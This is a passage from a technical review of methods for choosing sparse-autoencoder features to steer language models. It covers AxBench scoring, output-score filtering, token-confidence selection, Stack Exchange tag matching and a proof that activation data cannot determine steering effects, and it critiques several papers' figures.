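Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun gave different results because they sampled different instructions or because a language-model judge is unstable. Their appendix describes several further changes. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of gpt-4o-mini, and they matched the instructions to the type of concept, so a mathematical concept was tested on school maths problems rather than everyday instructions. An answer to a maths problem may well contain a mathematical concept without any steering.

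How Arad and colleagues averaged the ratings probably matters more. They averaged each rating over a concept's five test texts and then took the harmonic mean of the three averages. AxBench instead takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each text and then the ordinary mean over texts, as Jørgensen and Hansen explain.

Suppose one steered text ignores its instruction and another ignores the concept, so their ratings for concept, instruction and fluency are 2, 0, 2 and 0, 2, 2. AxBench scores each text separately, so both get 0 and their average is also 0. Averaging each rating across the texts first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2, even though neither text both expresses the concept and follows its instruction.

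Averaging first never lowers the score, because the harmonic mean is concave. It raises the score most when steering affects prompts unevenly, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

It's hard to tell how much each change contributed. Jørgensen and Hansen reran the SAE baseline with 100 random Neuronpedia features and AxBench's own order of averaging. Their results were largely consistent with the published ones, although they used neighbouring layers and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Bad luck in the original benchmark is therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores.

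The choice of steering factors may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. AxBench picks each factor by the benchmark score itself, whereas Arad and colleagues describe using the same ratio of generation success to perplexity as before, which ignores the concept's label.

### What the filter does to the average

Comparing the filtered and unfiltered runs avoids these problems because both use the same judge and arithmetic. But AxBench ties each concept to one feature, so when the filter rejects a feature, its concept drops out of the average, and no feature steers any better than before. The filtered score covers only the remaining concepts, while the published scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the other methods cover all 500.

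The surviving concepts may be easier for every method. A feature with a high output score strongly promotes a particular word, and a concept tied to a particular word is probably easier to produce by finetuning or prompting. A fair comparison would score the other methods on the same surviving concepts, or find a replacement feature for each rejected one. The May 2025 version of the paper does neither and doesn't report how many concepts survive each threshold. At layer 20, the score falls from 0.373 to 0.338 as the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.01, then jumps to 0.546 at 0.1, so the averages may be fairly noisy.

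The filtered scores show that the output score helps predict which features will do well with a judge that has never seen their logit-lens tokens, but they are much weaker evidence that SAEs now perform as well as supervised methods. Arad and colleagues write that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the score of the best representation-based method at layer 20. That percentage is the SAEs' 0.546 divided by LoRA's 0.602. The best method in that category is ReFT-r1, at 0.630, so the correct figure is 86.7%. At layer 31, filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 but score below LoRA and LoReFT. Prompting scores about twice as high as filtered SAEs at both layers.

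The paper's wording grew stronger between versions. In May, the abstract called filtered SAEs "competitive with supervised methods". In the version published in November at EMNLP, a natural-language-processing conference, Arad and colleagues kept the two- to threefold figure but described the result as matching existing supervised methods, a description the May table doesn't support.

### Cost and limits

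Computing an output score takes about 6 seconds per feature on one A40, a data-centre GPU. Scoring an SAE with 16,000 features therefore takes about 27 GPU-hours, and scoring one such SAE at each of the smaller model's 26 layers takes about 700. Few users would need to score every feature, and scoring ten candidates from a search takes a minute. Input scores take almost no compute when the activations are already available, as they are on Neuronpedia.

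Arad and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only residual-stream features, only Gemma 2 models with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and only steering with one feature at a time. The restriction to the residual stream could matter a good deal, given how poorly MLP features did on the output test in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments.

A more basic limit is that the output score measures only whether a feature promotes its own logit-lens tokens, not whether those tokens fit the concept a user wants. The business feature that promotes "war" could get an excellent output score and still be the wrong choice for business writing. The score can remove candidates that are unlikely to work, but the user has to find the candidates some other way and compare their logit-lens tokens with the intended concept.

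## Independent comparisons and a mathematical result

The experiments on the output score did not settle whether another measure would pick better features, or whether ordinary activation evidence would do nearly as well. Later work gives reason to take both possibilities seriously. A proof also shows that activation data are not, in general, enough to determine what steering will do.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

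In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs with easily labelled features are also better for steering. They trained 30 SAEs on each of three models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

To measure interpretability, they had a language model write an activation-based label for each feature, then use that label to predict which of 14 new passages would activate the feature. Ten of the 14 were random text, so a model that always answered "none" would score about 71% on a rarely active feature. To measure steering, they ran AxBench on 100 features per SAE, using the same labels as the target concepts.

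They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent among those with 520 or more active features. Each of those groups has only 15 SAEs, so the trend is uncertain.

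The tau was computed across whole SAEs, so it can't be used to choose individual features. In the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also steered with only the most interpretable 10% of features in each SAE. The average steering score was 35% lower than with all features on Gemma 2 2B and 19% lower on Gemma 2 9B, but 10% higher on Qwen.

Their examples show one way the scores can mislead. A feature for the symbol pi has a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0. Another feature scores only 0.57 for interpretability but 1.32 for steering, and its description is "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Almost any English text contains such words, so a judge could give the text a high concept rating whatever the feature does.

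### The change in token confidence

Wang and colleagues then proposed a rival to the output score, which measures how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. If $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities, they define

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{(i)}$$

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{unsteered}})$$

They compute this after the neutral prompt "From my experience," with an amplification factor of 10. The main experiments use $k = 1$, so only the top probability matters. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the change is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6.

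The paper describes a lower $C_k$ as higher confidence, which is correct for $k = 1$ but can be backwards for larger $k$. With $k = 2$, for example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while the sharper 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20. The mistake does not harm the selection, because Wang and colleagues rank features by the absolute size of the change and try both directions.

The change in token confidence does not depend on which token the feature promotes. If steering replaces "I" at 20% with "hair" at 20%, the change in confidence is zero, even though the model now predicts a different token. The output score would detect that difference if "hair" is among the feature's logit-lens tokens. But the change in token confidence can detect a feature that acts through tokens outside its logit-lens list.

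On AxBench, the new measure did better on average in all three models:

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report this as a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but the gains calculated from the table are 41%, 37% and 13%, which average 30%. The larger figure seems to come from subtracting percentages. Compared with using all features, the new measure raised scores by 146%, 133% and 104% in the three models, and the output score raised them by 75%, 70% and 80%. The differences average 52.52 percentage points.

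The new measure's advantage is also less consistent than the paper suggests. The output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. With the Gated design on Gemma 2 9B, for example, it scored 0.389 and the new measure scored 0.143. Across all 90 SAEs, the new measure was ahead by an average of 0.079, with a confidence interval from 0.026 to 0.131.

A larger problem is how they chose the features to report. For each SAE, they formed several subsets of the top-ranked features, some with only one feature, ran AxBench on them and kept the best result. This can raise the score even if the ranking is worthless. Suppose 10 of an SAE's 100 features score 1.3 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.13. Picking two features at random and reporting the higher score would give about 0.25 on average.

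Wang and colleagues gave both selectors subsets of the same size, but they don't say whether they also took the best of several attempts for the output score. They also chose $k$ based on the results it gave. With the least favourable value they tried, the new measure scored 0.245 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.302 on Qwen, barely above the output score. The two selectors may be closer than they appear in the table, and both look better than no selection partly because of this procedure.

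The same doubt applies to their most striking claim, that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection. Tau fell to 0.082 when they used the steering scores of the selected features. In the 2025 version, which used the percentage gain from selection, tau was −0.069. Neither value differs reliably from zero. But a score based on a handful of features is noisier than one based on 100, and noise alone would weaken the correlation.

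### Features labelled from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen took a different approach and improved the activation evidence itself. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. A feature counts as detecting a tag if it fires on more than a certain share of the tokens in posts with that tag, and rarely does so in other posts. They score each match with a version of the F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy:

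$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts the feature detects, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of untagged posts on which it fires. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a harsh penalty because it worked much better in practice. Their explanation is that a post may mention a topic without having its tag, so the threshold should favour posts that are mainly about the topic.

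They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They steered Gemma 2 9B with these features at layers 17 and 32. The AxBench scores came close to the published score for LoRA on several forums, but prompting still did better.

LoRA's published score isn't directly comparable, because it was measured on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, probably because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. But simpler labels don't fully explain SAE steering's improvement, because on the concept rating alone it nearly matched prompting with the tags, though it scored well below prompting with Neuronpedia's labels.

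The most important result about the output score is that performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen selected features without it. They also steered with the selected features under their original Neuronpedia labels, and these features did better than random ones even when selected without the output score. So the improvement doesn't come only from better labels, because careful activation evidence was already enough to identify features that steer well.

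This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features by how well they detected a concept made steering slightly worse. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches and could ignore any tag that no feature matched. The filter was also unlikely to help much, since at the same threshold of 0.001 it added only about 0.03 to the AxBench score in Arad and colleagues' own experiment at layer 31.

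The finding may not hold for other models. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well with the same method.

### What activation data cannot determine

Activation evidence works well, but Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, no amount of it makes intervention unnecessary.

They start by defining the quantity that someone who steers wants to know. Let $H$ be the model's internal state on a prompt, $F(H)$ an output such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the state. The intervention attribution is

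$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the state. Multiplying it by the intended change estimates the effect on one prompt, and the formula averages this estimate over prompts. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, the same kind of computation used to train the model.

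A small example shows how activation data can mislead. Suppose the state has two entries, which are always equal on natural text, and the output is a copy of the second. A linear probe, here a regression of the output on the first entry, has a slope of 1, so it predicts that raising the first entry by 1 will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the output depends only on the second entry.

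More data of the same kind would not help. Another model could copy the first entry instead. On natural text, the two models have identical states and outputs, so every correlation, regression or statistical test gives the same result for both. Yet raising the first entry has an effect of 1 in the new model and 0 in the original.

The general proof works the same way. It starts with any model and adds a term to its output that is zero on every observed state but slopes in a direction in which those states never vary. The observed data stay the same, but the effect of steering in that direction changes. Depending on the slope chosen, that effect can be any number, positive or negative.

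The proof applies only if steering pushes the state in a direction that the data do not cover. A large and varied enough dataset might leave no such direction. But Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, which can vary in at most ten directions, while the state has thousands of entries. Nearly all of a typical steering push fell outside the directions that the data covered.

### Testing gradients against probes

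Guo and colleagues tested their approach on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using 11 tasks such as naming capitals, doing arithmetic and finding antonyms. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. An importance measure called FDFI, which uses only activations and outputs, selected 39 features for this task. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 40.3%, although this altered the model's internal state only a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient method to have done better, so it is not a typical case.

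The broader results support the same conclusion. When single features were set to zero, gradients correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while probes did so in only 17–35%.

The probes' score is worse than a coin flip, but a prediction of no effect counts as an error, so the score doesn't mean that they usually get the direction of an effect wrong. These probes use only the last token of the prompt, so they predict zero for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens, however large its effect. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a real attribution and a probe prediction close to zero. Probes that averaged over all tokens picked up most of these missed effects but still overestimated the effects overall.

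Gradients were also better for choosing features. Among the candidates FDFI had selected, ranking by gradient put the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with three for FDFI's own ranking and one for the probe's.

These results are relevant to CorrSteer, a steering method that Cho, Wu and Koshiyama presented at the ICML conference in 2026, because it chooses features by correlation. In every combination of model and task, sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation. However, Guo and colleagues measured the effect of removing the features and counted a large effect in either direction as a success. The comparison shows that correlation is a weaker guide than attribution to how much a feature matters for an answer, but it does not show that CorrSteer produces worse text.

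### Why activation evidence can still work

The proof and the Stack Exchange experiment are compatible. The proof shows that activation data alone are consistent with any effect, so the data can't guarantee what a feature does. What activates a feature may still correlate with its effect in the models people actually train. SAE training gives some reason to expect this correlation, since it loosely ties a feature's decoder direction to the text where the feature fires.

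The two groups also set different tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 steering strengths for each feature to produce text about a broad topic. Guo and colleagues wanted to predict how a specific change would affect the probability of a specific answer. Steering with a baseball feature could produce text about baseball even if its effect on the probability of any given answer were unpredictable.

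### Small steps and large steps

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but the changes made in steering are rarely small. In one of Guo and colleagues' toy examples, the state is a single number $x$, equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the output is $x^2/4$. Setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 when $x$ is 2 and does nothing when $x$ is 0, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe gives exactly this value, but the gradient method gives −1 because the slope at 2 is steeper than the slope over the rest of the path to 0.

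In the language models, gradients were almost exact for small steps. When the steering strength equalled a feature's highest recorded activation, they still gave the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the real effect of most features differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. The Eiffel Tower feature needed a strength of roughly twice its highest activation, which is between these two levels.

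The output score uses much stronger steering, at ten times the activation of the strongest feature at that point, so it can rank features differently from a gradient. Suppose feature A raises a token's logit by 1 per unit of steering, up to a maximum of 3, while feature B raises it by a tenth of the square of the steering strength. At a strength of 0.5, A has the larger effect, adding 0.5 compared with 0.025 for B, but at a strength of 10, B adds 10 and A only 3.

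Real models can behave like this because they rescale the residual-stream vector to a roughly constant size before the unembedding. A very large push makes everything else in the vector small by comparison, so after rescaling, the output moves towards the feature's logit-lens tokens. A small push leaves the rest of the state intact, and much of its effect may come from how later layers respond.

Unlike the output score, intervention attribution also uses an output that the user specifies, so it can handle the business feature that promotes "war" if the user can express the goal as a probability to raise.

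### What a single score misses

Summarizing a feature's effect with a single number hides how much the effect varies between prompts. Guo and colleagues split the effect attributed to removing a feature into two parts. One comes from the feature's average activation, and the other from how its activation and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts. The second part was larger for a substantial share of features, so a feature with a modest average effect may matter a great deal on some prompts.

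None of these selection scores measures damage to the rest of the answer either. In Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, an alcohol feature added a warning about drinking to a French translation that remained correct. An ornithology feature at the same layer turned a biography of Walt Disney into the story of a bird raised in Argentina. The AxBench judge gave that answer a concept rating of 0, so the benchmark used to validate these scores can miss an obvious effect.

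Scores for single features are also a poor guide to how features combine. Attribution-selected sets had larger effects than FDFI-selected sets in three of the four models, but smaller ones in Gemma 2 2B. Individually strong features may duplicate or cancel one another's effects, so anyone steering with several at once needs to test the whole set.
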